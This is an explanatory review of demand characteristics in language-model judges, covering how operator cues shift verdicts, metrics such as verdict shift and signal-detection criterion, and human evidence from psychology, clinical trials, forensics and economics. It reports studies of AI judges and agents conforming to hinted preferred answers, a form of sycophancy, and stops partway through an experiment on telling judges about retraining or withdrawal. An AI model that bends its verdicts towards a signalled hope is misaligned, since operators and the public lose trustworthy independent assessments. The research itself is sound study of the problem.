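# Demand characteristics in language model judgments when operators signal a preferred answer

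## Who signals a preferred answer, and how a shift in verdicts is measured

Companies use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to check posts against a content policy or to review the output of other programs. Researchers use them to code documents and score other models. This practice is called LLM-as-a-judge. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes it as automated evaluation that replaces or supplements human judgment, and notes that the standard frameworks treat the judge as an independent scorer. The judge may not be independent when the prompt reveals which score somebody hopes for.

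The operator is the person or organisation that sets up a language model as a judge. The operator writes standing instructions once, covering the judge's role, the rules it should apply and the form its answer should take. Software then sends the model those instructions with a single item, and the model returns a verdict, meaning a label or score for that item. The software repeats the request for each item, often thousands of times, changing only the item. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used a typical template, which showed the judge a question and an AI-written response and asked for a verdict of safe or unsafe, a score from 1 to 5 and a one-sentence reason. Because the standing instructions accompany every item, one stray phrase in them can affect every verdict in the batch.

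Developers train models to take operators seriously. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith count operators among those whose instructions a model should give weight to. They also warn that helpfulness does not mean "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". A model acting as a judge therefore has to give weight to an operator's instructions without following them naively or trying to please.

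### Inferring a hope and conforming to it

Demand characteristics are cues that tell a participant in a study what result the researcher hopes to find. The participant may then, knowingly or not, help to produce that result. The term comes from psychology. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) counted even campus rumours and the laboratory setting among these cues. For a language model, the equivalent is anything in the prompt or its surroundings that points to the answer someone hopes for or expects.

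Testing whether the model infers which verdict the operator hopes for requires a different experiment from testing whether its verdict then conforms to that hope. In *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, Corneille and Lush (2022) similarly distinguish between human participants' awareness of a hypothesis, their motivation to comply with it, and the strategy they use to do so.

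Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested separately whether models could recognize a person's preferred side and whether their answers followed it. They gave models emails, browsing histories and similar material that revealed a person's leanings, for instance liberal or conservative. When asked only to name the side the material pointed to, each of 11 models was right more than 80% of the time. When 15 models answered a question with such material in view, they took the preferred side in 43% to 58% of cases, depending on how the cue was presented. Each scenario appeared with cues towards both sides, so a model that ignored the cue and always took the same side would also score about 50%. We can therefore learn little from a rate of agreement with a cue unless we know what the model would have answered without it.

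A verdict can also shift when the model hasn't inferred that anyone prefers a particular answer. The word "failure" might make that label more likely just by appearing in the prompt. So a shift in verdicts is evidence that the cue had an effect, but showing that the model inferred a preference takes further work.

### Five kinds of signal

Suppose an online marketplace uses a judge to check sellers' listings against its rules. The marketplace's preferred answer could reach the judge in five ways.

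| Kind of signal | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct order | "Mark every listing in this batch as compliant." |
| Asserted verdict | "An expert has already reviewed this listing and found that it breaks the rules." |
| Stated wish | "We are hoping for a low violation count this quarter." |
| Stated consequence | "Sellers whose listings fail will lose their accounts." |
| Inferable wish | The prompt includes an email thread in which managers celebrate a falling violation count. |

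Operators' signals differ in how much the model must infer. When the operator directly orders an answer, the model has nothing to infer, so its obedience is evidence only about conformity. A hint tests both whether the model infers the preference and whether it conforms, so a model that doesn't follow the hint may have missed it or resisted it.

A prompt can assert a verdict without stating what the operator wants. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, told judges that a domain expert had pre-screened a piece of work and had "determined with confidence" that it left requirements unmet. A judge that adopts this verdict may be deferring to expertise rather than to the operator's preference. The case still belongs here because it arises constantly in ordinary workflows. Brown and colleagues point out that a judge's prompt often includes a human reviewer's note, a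 label from a cheaper first screening or a rubric that anticipates a particular failure, all usually well meant.

Stated wishes arise most naturally in research. In *Inference After Coding Agents* (2026), AI agents analysed data after being asked for a "compelling finding". This request implies that a null result would disappoint, but it doesn't specify which result to report. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) tests a weaker and a stronger signal separately. In one condition, the prompt stated a belief about the answer. In another, it told the agent to select, from several defensible analyses, the result that "most closely aligns" with the hypothesis, which is close to a direct order.

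A stated consequence is the most ambiguous of the five. Gupta and colleagues told judges, in separate conditions, that models with consistently low scores would be retrained, that they would be permanently withdrawn, or that models with high scores would reach millions of users. None of these statements specifies which verdict the operator wants, so the judge has to infer it. An operator running a safety audit, for example, might want an unsafe model withdrawn.

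### Legitimate instructions and demand cues

Operators are entitled to decide what their judges look for. "Flag a listing only if it offers a banned product" defines the correct verdict. "When in doubt, let it pass" sets a threshold for flagging, and a marketplace that loses honest sellers over false accusations has good reason to choose a high one. Both instructions change verdicts, but neither is a demand cue, because the operator has chosen the change openly and anyone can check the verdicts against the written rule. A demand cue, such as a remark that management hopes for few violations this quarter, signals a preferred result without changing the rule or whether a listing breaks it.

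Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrow a distinction from research on organisational control. An organisation configures a control when it assigns the task of accepting or rejecting work. The judge enacts the control by applying a threshold for how much evidence of a fault is enough to reject the work. A written threshold is part of the configuration. A cue can move the enacted threshold without changing the configuration, in which case nobody has chosen the new threshold and nobody may know about it.

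Most cases can be settled by asking whether the sentence would change the correct verdict for a disinterested person applying the written rules. The answer is unclear for a sentence like "most of our sellers are honest". It gives information about how common violations are, which can reasonably tip a doubtful case, because whether following a cue is rational depends largely on how much information it carries. But it also signals how many violations the operator expects the judge to find.

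A request for thoroughness can also signal a preferred answer. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) considers an agent asked to reproduce a published result by trying "alternative defensible approaches" and choosing the one closest to the original. Trying several approaches is an ordinary robustness check, but choosing by closeness to the published number settles the answer in advance. A researcher can write such a request in good faith by describing the task in terms of the result they expect.

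A direct order to pass everything differs from a signaled preference because the operator isn't asking for a judgment, so a model that complies hasn't misjudged anything. The harm occurs if the operator later presents the labels as an independent assessment.

### How the subject relates to sycophancy

The closest established term in research on language models is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the person it serves at the expense of accuracy. Researchers disagree about how broadly the term applies. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and classifies sycophancy along two dimensions. The first is whether a model defers to a user's position, such as a factual claim or an opinion, or flatters the user as a person by playing to their traits or emotions. The second is whether it does so explicitly, through outright agreement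 or praise, or implicitly, through framing, omission and tone. Of the 70 papers, 44 cover explicit agreement with a checkable error, and only one covers implicit deference to a user's traits.

Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, 94.3% of whom agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. But when the experts rated 24 specific behaviours, any two of them were likely to differ considerably (the reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.18, where 1 is perfect). This disagreement affects comparisons between models. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on a benchmark that tests whether models abandon correct facts under challenge, but as the least sycophantic on one that tests for social validation.

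A judge that shifts its verdicts towards the result its operator hopes for falls on the position side of the taxonomy, usually in the explicit and checkable category, since one can compare a verdict with a correct label. The taxonomy fits only loosely, because it describes deference to a user who holds a view, while an operator may have no view about any single item and only a hope about the overall result. The studies also differ in how they use "implicit". Ye and colleagues use it to describe the model's reply, while Gema and colleagues use it to describe the cue.

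Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a rival definition that requires a cue from the user, a shift in the response towards it, and a resulting loss of epistemic integrity, by which they mean grounding in truth, evidence and appropriate correction. The answer need not be false. For example, a hint of leniency might lead the marketplace's judge to clear an innocent listing that it would otherwise have flagged. A definition tied to accuracy would not count this as sycophancy, but Li and colleagues' definition might, if the judge relied on the hint instead of reading the listing. The term "demand characteristics" avoids this disagreement because it refers to the cues in the prompt, whatever the model does with them.

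### Verdict shift and flips

To measure the effect of a cue, an experimenter first needs an uncued baseline, the verdicts that the judge gives on the same items when the cue is absent. The verdict shift is the change, in percentage points, in how often the judge returns a given label once the cue is added. Gupta and colleagues calculate it item by item. They score a verdict of unsafe as 1 and a verdict of safe as 0, subtract the uncued score from the cued score for each item, average the differences over all N items and multiply by 100:

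verdict shift = (100 / N) × Σ (cued verdict − uncued verdict)

Each item serves as its own control, so a difference between easy and hard items cannot masquerade as an effect of the cue.

The verdict shift is a net figure, so changes in opposite directions cancel. If a cue turns 50 verdicts from safe to unsafe and 50 others from unsafe to safe, the shift is zero even though 100 verdicts changed. Counting each changed verdict as a flip avoids this. A flip is harmful if the cue makes a correct verdict wrong, and helpful if it makes a wrong verdict correct.

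Brown and colleagues report a harmful flip rate, which is the share of initially correct verdicts that became wrong when a cue was added. They had each item judged three times without a cue and took the majority verdict, then had it judged three more times with a cue that pointed against that majority. Every correct verdict thus faced an opposing cue. A real operator usually prefers the same answer for a whole batch, which opposes only some of the correct verdicts. The harmful flip rate therefore measures how easily correct verdicts change under an opposing cue, and is not a forecast of the error rate in a working system.

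A model can return different verdicts to identical requests, so some shifts may be due to chance. If an experimenter selects only the items that a judge got right the first time, the judge will get some of them wrong the second time, even without a cue. Majority votes reduce this noise, and a second uncued run measures how much remains. Adding any sentence to the prompt might also affect the judge, even if the sentence favors no answer. Experimenters can check for this with a placebo cue, a neutral sentence similar to the real cue in length and style. Brown and colleagues used a placebo of matched length when they compared different wordings of their cue.

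### Sensitivity and criterion

Flips and shifts do not reveal whether a judge has become worse at telling good items from bad or merely more reluctant to flag. Signal detection theory, a framework from the study of perception, separates the two. Sensitivity, written d', is how far apart the two classes of item look to the judge. The criterion, written c, is where the judge draws the line between them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

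d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here a hit is a flag on an item that breaks the rules, and a false alarm is a flag on an item that does not. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A positive c means the judge is conservative and needs more evidence before it flags an item.

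Accuracy alone can hide which way a model tends to err. Dong and colleagues tested two small models on when to call an outside tool. The models had almost the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but one rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

Suppose the marketplace has 1,000 listings, 100 of which break the rules, and someone adds a cue for leniency to the judge's instructions.

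| | Uncued | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged (hits) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 65 of 100 (65%) |
| Compliant listings flagged (false alarms) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 45 of 900 (5%) |
| Total flags | 170 | 110 |
| Correct verdicts | 890 | 920 |
| Sensitivity, d' | 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 | 0.39 + 1.64 = 2.03 |
| Criterion, c | −½ (0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22 | −½ (0.39 − 1.64) = 0.63 |

Flags fall from 17% of listings to 11%, a verdict shift of −6 percentage points. Accuracy rises from 89% to 92% because compliant listings are much more common than violations. An operator who looked only at accuracy would think the cue had improved the judge, but 15 more violations reach the public. If every changed verdict went from a flag to a pass, the cue caused 15 harmful flips and 45 helpful ones. The harmful flips are 1.7% of the 890 verdicts that were correct at first but 19% of the 80 violations that the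 judge had caught, so a flip rate is hard to interpret without its denominator.

Most of the change is in the criterion, c. If c had moved to 0.63 and d' had stayed at 2.12, the judge would have raised about 108 flags, close to the actual 110. If d' had fallen to 2.03 and c had stayed at 0.22, it would have raised about 176, slightly more than before the cue. An operator can offset a shifted criterion by asking for a stricter threshold, but changing the threshold can't restore a lost ability to tell violations from compliant listings.

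Even the small drop in d' may be an artifact of the formulas, which assume that the evidence varies equally within both classes. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) recommends fitting a model that lets the two spreads differ. In this example, if the evidence varied about 0.8 times as much among violations as among compliant listings, moving the threshold alone would produce both columns of the table.

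Measurements on real models show a similar pattern, although d' also shifts slightly. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested prompt changes that should bias the response without altering the evidence. Reordering the answer options moved c by 0.78 on average and d' by 0.16, with no consistent direction for d'. Adding a sentence about the base rate, the share of items that belong to each class, moved c by 0.42 and d' by 0.13. None of these prompts signaled a preferred answer, so the results don't establish what an operator's cue does. They do suggest that a change of 0.09 in d' is too small to count as evidence of a less discerning judge. They also suggest that a criterion depends on both the model and the prompt, so a value measured under one set of instructions cannot be applied to another.

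## Evidence from people: guessed hypotheses, expectant experimenters and unblinded assessors

Psychologists worried about demand characteristics long before the term existed. Orne opened his 1962 paper with a complaint from 1908 that people in experiments cheerfully report whatever the investigator is most eager to find. Later researchers extended the worry to the experimenters who run a study and the assessors who score its results. An assessor is the closest human counterpart to a model judge, since both classify material that someone else produced. But most methods for detecting the effect of a cue come from work on participants and experimenters.

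### Participants who guess the hypothesis

Orne argued that people who agree to take part in an experiment become unusually compliant. When he asked some casual acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour, they typically replied "Why?" When he asked a similar group to do them as part of a short experiment, they typically replied "Where?"

One of Orne's associates, Thomas Menaker, looked for a task so dull that people would refuse to continue. He gave each participant about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to a sheet, took away the participant's watch and promised to return eventually. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up. In a harsher version, a card told participants to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start another. They worked for several hours and afterwards explained the task as an endurance test or something similar. Orne called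 this work informal, with only three or four people in each group. It shows only that people obey odd orders in a laboratory.

Volunteers usually value science and want the study to succeed, so Orne expected them to try to work out the hypothesis and then respond in a way that supports it. In his first study of the idea, the predicted effect appeared only in people who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. That fits his account, but Orne recognised that people may also infer a hypothesis from their own behaviour, in which case the behaviour would have led to the guess.

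Orne suspected that a cue works best when it conveys the purpose of a study without being obvious. People who fully realize what the experimenter wants may lean the other way in order to be honest. He pointed to a similar reversal among experimenters, whose bias shrank when the psychologist Robert Rosenthal paid them for "good results". If Orne was right, a stronger cue need not produce a larger shift.

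Other psychologists doubted that everyone wants to help. In 1972 Weber and Cook described four roles participants may adopt. The good participant tries to confirm the hypothesis, and the negative participant tries to undermine it. The faithful participant follows the instructions exactly, while the apprehensive participant worries about being evaluated and gives whatever answer looks best. A small average effect may therefore hide opposite reactions to the same cue from good and negative participants.

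Earlier researchers had reported that people deprived of normal sights and sounds became disoriented, lost concentration and sometimes hallucinated. Orne and Scheibe (1964), in *The contribution of nondeprivation factors in the production of sensory deprivation effects*, tested how far cues could produce these effects without the deprivation. Twenty male students each spent four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich, where they could hear cars and birds. Ten of them first met an experimenter in a white coat, who took a medical history beside a tray labelled "Emergency Tray" and later showed them a red alarm button. The experimenter told the other ten that they were controls for a sensory deprivation study, and did not wear the white coat at the start or use the tray or button.

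On 13 of 14 measures, the students who had seen the medical props differed from the controls in the direction that deprivation researchers had reported. Six of the differences were significant at a lenient 10% threshold, and a combined test of all 14 gave p = 0.001. One student pressed the button, citing "disorganization of senses". The experimenter knew which group each student belonged to when he interviewed them and noted their symptoms, so his expectations may have influenced the clinical ratings. Orne and Scheibe made no claim about how much of the original deprivation findings came from cues.

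Cues can affect even a bodily response. Orne (1969), in *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls*, describes a lie-detector experiment he ran with Gustafson. They told some students that the machine fails only on psychopaths and habitual liars, so these students had a reason to want to be caught. They told others that highly intelligent and mature people can beat it. Each student then concealed a number. After the first round, the experimenter told a randomly chosen half of each group that the machine had found the number. In the second round, students who had got the result they wanted gave weaker skin responses to their new number, which made them harder to detect. The instructions asked for no particular response and changed only what it would mean to be caught, much as a stated consequence in a judge's prompt changes what a verdict would mean.

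### Quasi-controls

Orne thought that every experiment contains cues, so he looked for ways to learn what they convey. He called these methods quasi-controls because they resemble control groups, except that the participants help work out the cues instead of just going without the treatment.

The simplest way to check whether participants guessed the hypothesis is to ask them afterwards what they thought the study was about. Orne warned that these interviews can involve a "pact of ignorance". A participant who admits to having seen through the study may be disqualified, and the experimenter would then have to find a replacement, so neither has much reason to raise the subject. He advised interviewers to begin with open questions, not to accept "I don't know" as an answer and, ideally, not to know how the participant had behaved. Even a careful interview may mislead, since a participant may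 work out the hypothesis only at the very end of the study or during the interview itself.

In the "non-experiment", people from the same population as the subjects never undergo the procedure. In a drug study, the researcher would show them the pill, read them the instructions and ask them to fill in the questionnaires as if they had taken it. Their answers come in the same form as the real data, so the researcher can compare the two directly. Gema and colleagues' test of whether models could name a person's preferred side works in much the same way.

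Orne's third method uses simulators. In his research on hypnosis, people who could not be hypnotised pretended to be, in front of an experimenter who did not know who was pretending. They could deceive experienced hypnotists. If simulators and hypnotised people behave alike, the behaviour is not evidence of a special hypnotic state.

None of these methods can prove that cues caused a result. If people who only heard about a procedure give the same answers as those who went through it, the cues were enough to let people guess the answer, but the real participants may still have responded for other reasons.

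Iarygina, Hornbæk and Mottelson (2025), in *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments*, used a thought experiment of this sort to study the illusion of owning a virtual body. Participants gave responses that fitted the hypothesis even when they had not experienced the illusion. In a separate typing study, people who believed they were testing a research-based keyboard not only rated the experience more highly but also typed better.

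### Experimenters who expect a result

Orne distinguished experimenter bias, which depends on what the experimenter hopes for or expects, from demand characteristics, which depend on what the participant perceives. An experimenter's hopes can affect how they treat participants, select cases, observe behaviour, and record and analyse data. Only the effect on treatment requires the participant to pick up on anything. Physicists once reported seeing "N rays", a form of radiation that does not exist, in experiments that had no participants to guess their hypothesis.

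Rosenthal produced the best-known evidence in the 1960s. In a 1963 experiment with Kermit Fode, 12 students each trained five rats to choose the darker arm of a maze. Rosenthal and Fode told half the students that their rats had been bred to do well in mazes and the other half that theirs had been bred to do badly. They had actually assigned ordinary rats at random. Over five days, with ten trials a day, the supposedly bright rats averaged 2.32 correct choices a day and the supposedly dull ones averaged 1.54.

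Rosenthal and Fode also studied how people judge faces. Ten student experimenters showed participants photographs and asked how successful the person in each had been, on a scale from −10 to +10. Earlier raters had placed these faces near zero. Some experimenters expected average ratings of about +5 and others about −5, but all read out the same instructions. Those who expected high ratings obtained higher ones, though only by about half a point, compared with a ten-point difference in expectations.

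Neither experiment compares the effect of an expectation with that of a real treatment. Rosenthal's expectancy-control design measures both effects by varying treatment and expectation independently. The researcher assigns half the treated cases to experimenters who believe the cases are treated and half to experimenters who believe they are untreated, then splits the untreated cases the same way. Comparing treated with untreated cases gives the effect of the treatment, and comparing cases by what the experimenter believed gives the effect of expectation.

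Burnham used this design in 1966 with rats that had undergone either brain surgery or a sham operation, and mislabeled about half of each group. The label affected the rats' maze learning about as much as the surgery did. In an ordinary study, experimenters know which animals had surgery, so the researcher would have attributed both effects to the surgery.

In 1978 Rosenthal and Rubin reviewed 345 studies of expectancy effects in eight areas of research. Roughly a third had found a statistically significant effect in the predicted direction, compared with the one in 20 expected by chance. The average effect ranged from less than 0.2 standard deviations in laboratory interviews and reaction-time tasks to about 1.7 in animal learning. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores usually spread around their average.) Because the effect varied so much between areas, the overall average is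 a poor guide to what to expect in a new task.

Critics disputed both the findings and the explanation. In 1968 Barber and Silver argued that many of the early studies relied on faulty statistics, and that student experimenters might have misrecorded or invented data. Barber and other colleagues then tried five times to reproduce the effect and failed. If some students did write down what they expected to see, the results give less support to Rosenthal's idea that experimenters subtly communicate their expectations, but they are more relevant to judges, whose only task is to record a verdict.

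Psychologists' interest in the subject faded after the 1970s. *Low Hopes, High Expectations* (Klein, Doyen and colleagues, 2012) examined the methods sections of 346 experimental studies from one volume each of a leading social psychology journal (176 studies) and a leading general psychology journal (170). Most of the laboratory studies did not make clear whether an experimenter was present during the session. Most studies also reported no check on whether participants had guessed the purpose, even when the researchers had deceived them about it. Researchers may have taken precautions they didn't report, but readers cannot judge the risk without that information.

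Klein and colleagues suggest that automation is one reason for the neglect. Computers now run many sessions, so experimenters have fewer chances to convey their expectations through tone of voice or facial expression. Rosenthal had foreseen this, but he noted that somebody still has to program the computer. Participants can infer what that person expects from the text on the screen, as the keyboard study illustrates. Similarly, a language model judge has only the operator's written material to go on.

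### Assessors who know which answer is wanted

Blinded assessors in a clinical trial judge whether each patient has improved, without knowing who received the treatment. Differences between the results of blinded and unblinded trials may not be due to blinding, because blinded trials may also be larger and better run, as Hróbjartsson explains in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*. Trials that use both kinds of assessor on the same patients provide a fairer test of the value of blinding.

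Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, pooled 21 such trials, with 4,391 patients and mostly subjective outcomes. On average, unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit of treatment by 36%, measured by the odds ratio (the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it). The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 57%.

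*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* attributes this bias to assessors misclassifying a median of 3% of patients per trial. A hypothetical trial with 100 treated and 100 untreated patients shows how so few changes can have a large effect.

| | Bad outcomes, treated | Bad outcomes, untreated | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded assessor | 15 of 100 | 20 of 100 | (15/85) ÷ (20/80) = 0.71 |
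| Unblinded assessor | 12 of 100 | 23 of 100 | (12/88) ÷ (23/77) = 0.46 |

The unblinded assessor has changed the verdict on six of the 200 patients (3%), and the odds ratio has fallen by 35%. Both assessors report 35 bad outcomes, so the net shift in verdicts across the trial is zero. Checking how often the assessors agree would not help much either, because in the median real trial blinded and unblinded assessors disagreed about 22% of patients, mostly for reasons that favoured neither side.

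Unblinded assessors also exaggerate treatment effects when they score patients on a scale. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of research on trial methods, reports an average exaggeration of 0.23 standard deviations for subjective scales. But unblinded assessment made almost no difference when the review pooled studies that mixed subjective outcomes with objective ones, such as deaths, which assessors have little room to misjudge even if they want the treatment to work.

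Subjectivity can't be the whole explanation, because *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* found no effect of unblinded assessors on reports of harm from medicines, even for subjective harms. Assessors may care more about whether a drug works than about its side effects. This analysis also compared different trials, so it has the weakness that Hróbjartsson identified. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a later meta-analysis, accordingly rates the evidence from comparisons between trials as low certainty and the evidence from comparisons within trials as moderate certainty. Both kinds of comparison suggest that benefits are exaggerated without blinding.

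Expert witnesses are an even closer parallel to a language model judge with an operator, because one side hires them and hopes for a particular opinion. Studies of real court cases had found that experts' scores tended to favour the side that hired them. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that such studies cannot explain why. Lawyers may choose experts who already favour their side.

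Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues removed that possibility in a 2013 experiment, *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on two standard measures of risk. After a short meeting with a lawyer, some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution group tended to give higher risk scores, by as much as 0.85 standard deviations. The gap was wider on a checklist that requires judgments of personality than on one based mostly on facts such as age and previous offences.

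Researchers call this adversarial allegiance. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* suggests that being hired makes experts feel part of a team, and that they may then unconsciously give more weight to evidence for their side, which would make the bias hard for them to notice. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* cites surveys in which evaluators saw more bias in their colleagues than in themselves and named willpower and introspection as remedies.

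Irrelevant details of a case can have a similar effect even when no side has hired the expert. In 2006 Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier. They said that the pair came from a notorious case in which the FBI had wrongly declared a match. Three examiners now called their pair a non-match, one found the evidence insufficient, and one repeated the original verdict.

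A second 2006 experiment, by Dror and Charlton, included an uncued baseline. Six examiners re-examined prints from their own past cases, some with a cue such as a suspect's confession. They changed 4 of 24 verdicts with a cue and 2 of 24 without one. The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few verdicts it could easily be due to chance.

Some forensic laboratories limit the problem by controlling the order in which examiners receive information. Krane and colleagues proposed this procedure for DNA evidence in 2008 and called it sequential unmasking. The analyst interprets the sample from the crime scene and records the result before seeing the suspect's DNA profile. A colleague who knows the whole case decides what to release and when. The laboratory can withhold a confession altogether because the analyst doesn't need it, but it can only delay the suspect's profile, which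 the analyst needs for the comparison. In a later version, Dror and colleagues let analysts revise their first interpretation within limits if they document the change.

### Deliberate demand and the case for small effects

Economists have recently tried to put an upper limit on demand effects by creating strong ones on purpose. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, told some participants that they would "do us a favor" by choosing a higher action than they normally would, such as working harder or giving more. They asked others for a lower one. Suppose a is the average choice people would make if no experimenter were involved, a⁺ the average after a request to go higher and a⁻ the average after a request to go lower. If the deliberate requests are at least as powerful as any accidental cue, then:

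a⁻ ≤ a ≤ a⁺

The same reasoning gives limits for the difference between a treatment group (1) and a control group (0), by pushing the two groups in opposite directions:

a₁⁻ − a₀⁺ ≤ a₁ − a₀ ≤ a₁⁺ − a₀⁻

Only about 5% of participants did the opposite of what the experimenter asked. Orne feared that people might do this when a cue is too obvious, and the method would fail if they commonly did.

Across seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants, the gap between people asked to choose more and people asked to choose less ranged from 0.25 standard deviations, for paid work, to 1 standard deviation, for how much people returned to a stranger who had trusted them with money. In further experiments, the researchers said only that they expected participants to choose more or less than usual, and the gap shrank to between 0.1 and 0.3 standard deviations. The published version, *Measuring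 and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018), reports bounds averaging 0.13 standard deviations and concludes that typical demand effects are probably modest. That conclusion depends on the milder statement being the realistic one, because an open request for a favour can move participants a good deal further.

Survey experiments in political science support the same conclusion. *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, discusses work by Mummolo and Peterson, who ran five surveys with 12,828 respondents in all. They repeated established experiments, on subjects such as choosing news stories and supporting a war, and told some respondents what the researchers expected to find. These respondents were more likely to identify the hypothesis afterwards, but the experiments' results were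 much the same. When Mummolo and Peterson offered 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis, one effect grew by 14 percentage points among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The offer had no clear effect in samples from a commercial survey company.

The blog post also reports a less reassuring explanation for this result from another researcher, Sood, who suggests that the participants weren't paying attention. Mummolo and Peterson's own checks lend this some support, since many respondents could not pick the hypothesis out of a list minutes after reading it.

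Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, tested whether an ill-intentioned researcher could use demand to overturn a known result. Using the "favor" wording with 236 undergraduates and about 1,500 online participants, they asked the two groups in each comparison to change their behavior in opposite directions. Among the undergraduates, matching each donation to a food bank increased what it received by $7.65 when the researchers made no request. When they asked people with matched donations to give less and people with unmatched donations to give more, the difference was still $6.20. They failed to erase or reverse any of the established effects they tested.

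Earlier research on choices between sooner and later payments had found that people were no less patient when the sooner payment was immediate. Opposing requests nevertheless created a false effect, producing a statistically significant difference in both online groups, though not among the undergraduates. The online participants were somewhat more responsive, but their number also mattered, because a large sample can make a very small shift significant. The same can happen when a judge classifies thousands of items.

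*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* adds null results from 2,254 participants who received explicit cues. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the field and conclude that the potential impact of demand is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it. The reviewers helped produce much of this evidence, since de Quidt developed the bounding method and Vesterlund and Wilson worked on the 2024 study. They submitted an earlier version of the review in December 2024, so the evidence is older than the 2026 date suggests.

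### Why some effects look large and others small

The disagreement is partly about consequences, since some of the effects are similar in size. The gap between high and low requests was about 0.2 standard deviations in both of Winichakul and colleagues' online samples, close to the 0.23 by which unblinded assessors exaggerated scores on subjective scales. The economists call their effect small because it rarely reverses a finding, while the medical researchers call theirs substantial because it changes how good a treatment appears. When yes-or-no verdicts are evenly split, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations shifts them by 10 percentage points.

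Economists also care mainly about differences between conditions. As de Quidt and colleagues note, a cue that affects the treatment and control groups equally cancels out when a researcher compares them. But the cue can still bias a total. If an online marketplace counts the listings that break its rules, for example, a cue that makes the judge more lenient towards every listing biases the count downward.

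Ambiguity explains some of the remaining variation. Forensic experts diverged more on personality judgments than on factual items, and unblinded assessors had their clearest effects on subjective outcomes. Participants in the economics experiments were deciding how much of their own money to give away or how hard to work, and they had their own preferences to guide them. An assessor who can't tell whether a wound counts as healed has no such preference, so a hint about the hoped-for answer may determine the judgment.

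Payment is a less convincing explanation. De Quidt and colleagues found that people responded about as much to the experimenter's signals when choices had real stakes as when they were hypothetical. Payment did affect some of Mummolo and Peterson's respondents when it rewarded the hoped-for answer. An expert witness who would like to be hired again has a similar incentive, and also has a relationship with the client that an anonymous online participant lacks. The experiments do not show how much the incentive and the relationship each contribute.

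It also matters whether people are judging themselves. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* cites an exaggeration of 0.56 standard deviations when patients who know their treatment report their own outcomes, more than twice the figure for assessors. Some of that may be a real change in how patients feel, just as Orne and Scheibe believed that the students in their comfortable room had truly suffered. An assessor's error is easier to interpret, because the assessor's knowing who was treated cannot change the condition of a patient who has already been examined.

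Finally, a cue can only affect people who take it in. De Quidt and colleagues found some evidence that attentive participants responded more strongly, which fits Sood's explanation for the null results in surveys. Averages from distracted online workers may therefore understate how strongly a careful reader would respond. A language model processes every word of its instructions, so human inattention is a poor reason to expect equally small effects in a model judge.

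## Experiments that change one sentence in a text-only judge's prompt

A text-only judge has no tools for running code or looking things up, so its prompt is its only input. A researcher can therefore test the effect of one sentence simply by having the judge assess the same items before and after changing it. Any difference beyond ordinary random variation must come from the new wording.

Researchers have rarely used this design to test the effect of plainly stating what the operator hopes for. Most of the altered sentences describe the consequences of a verdict, name the source of an item or rephrase the question. A study of software code comes closest to testing a stated wish, but its prompts also include an order to give the desired answer.

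Random variation differs greatly between experiments. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) repeated a set of comparisons between two models without changing anything, and 21.2% of the outcomes for individual prompts changed. The two models were almost evenly matched, so many of the comparisons were probably close. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5-mini the same yes-or-no questions three times, and its answers disagreed on only 0.8% of items. In a set of 150 items, random changes would typically move the total up or down by almost 4 percentage points at the higher rate and by less than 1 point at the lower rate.

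### Telling a judge what will happen to the model it scores

In April 2026, Gupta and colleagues tested whether judges change their verdicts when told what a low or high score will lead to. They assembled 1,520 responses to prompts from three benchmarks: HarmBench (harmful requests), WildGuard (adversarial prompts from real use), and MT-Bench (ordinary questions).

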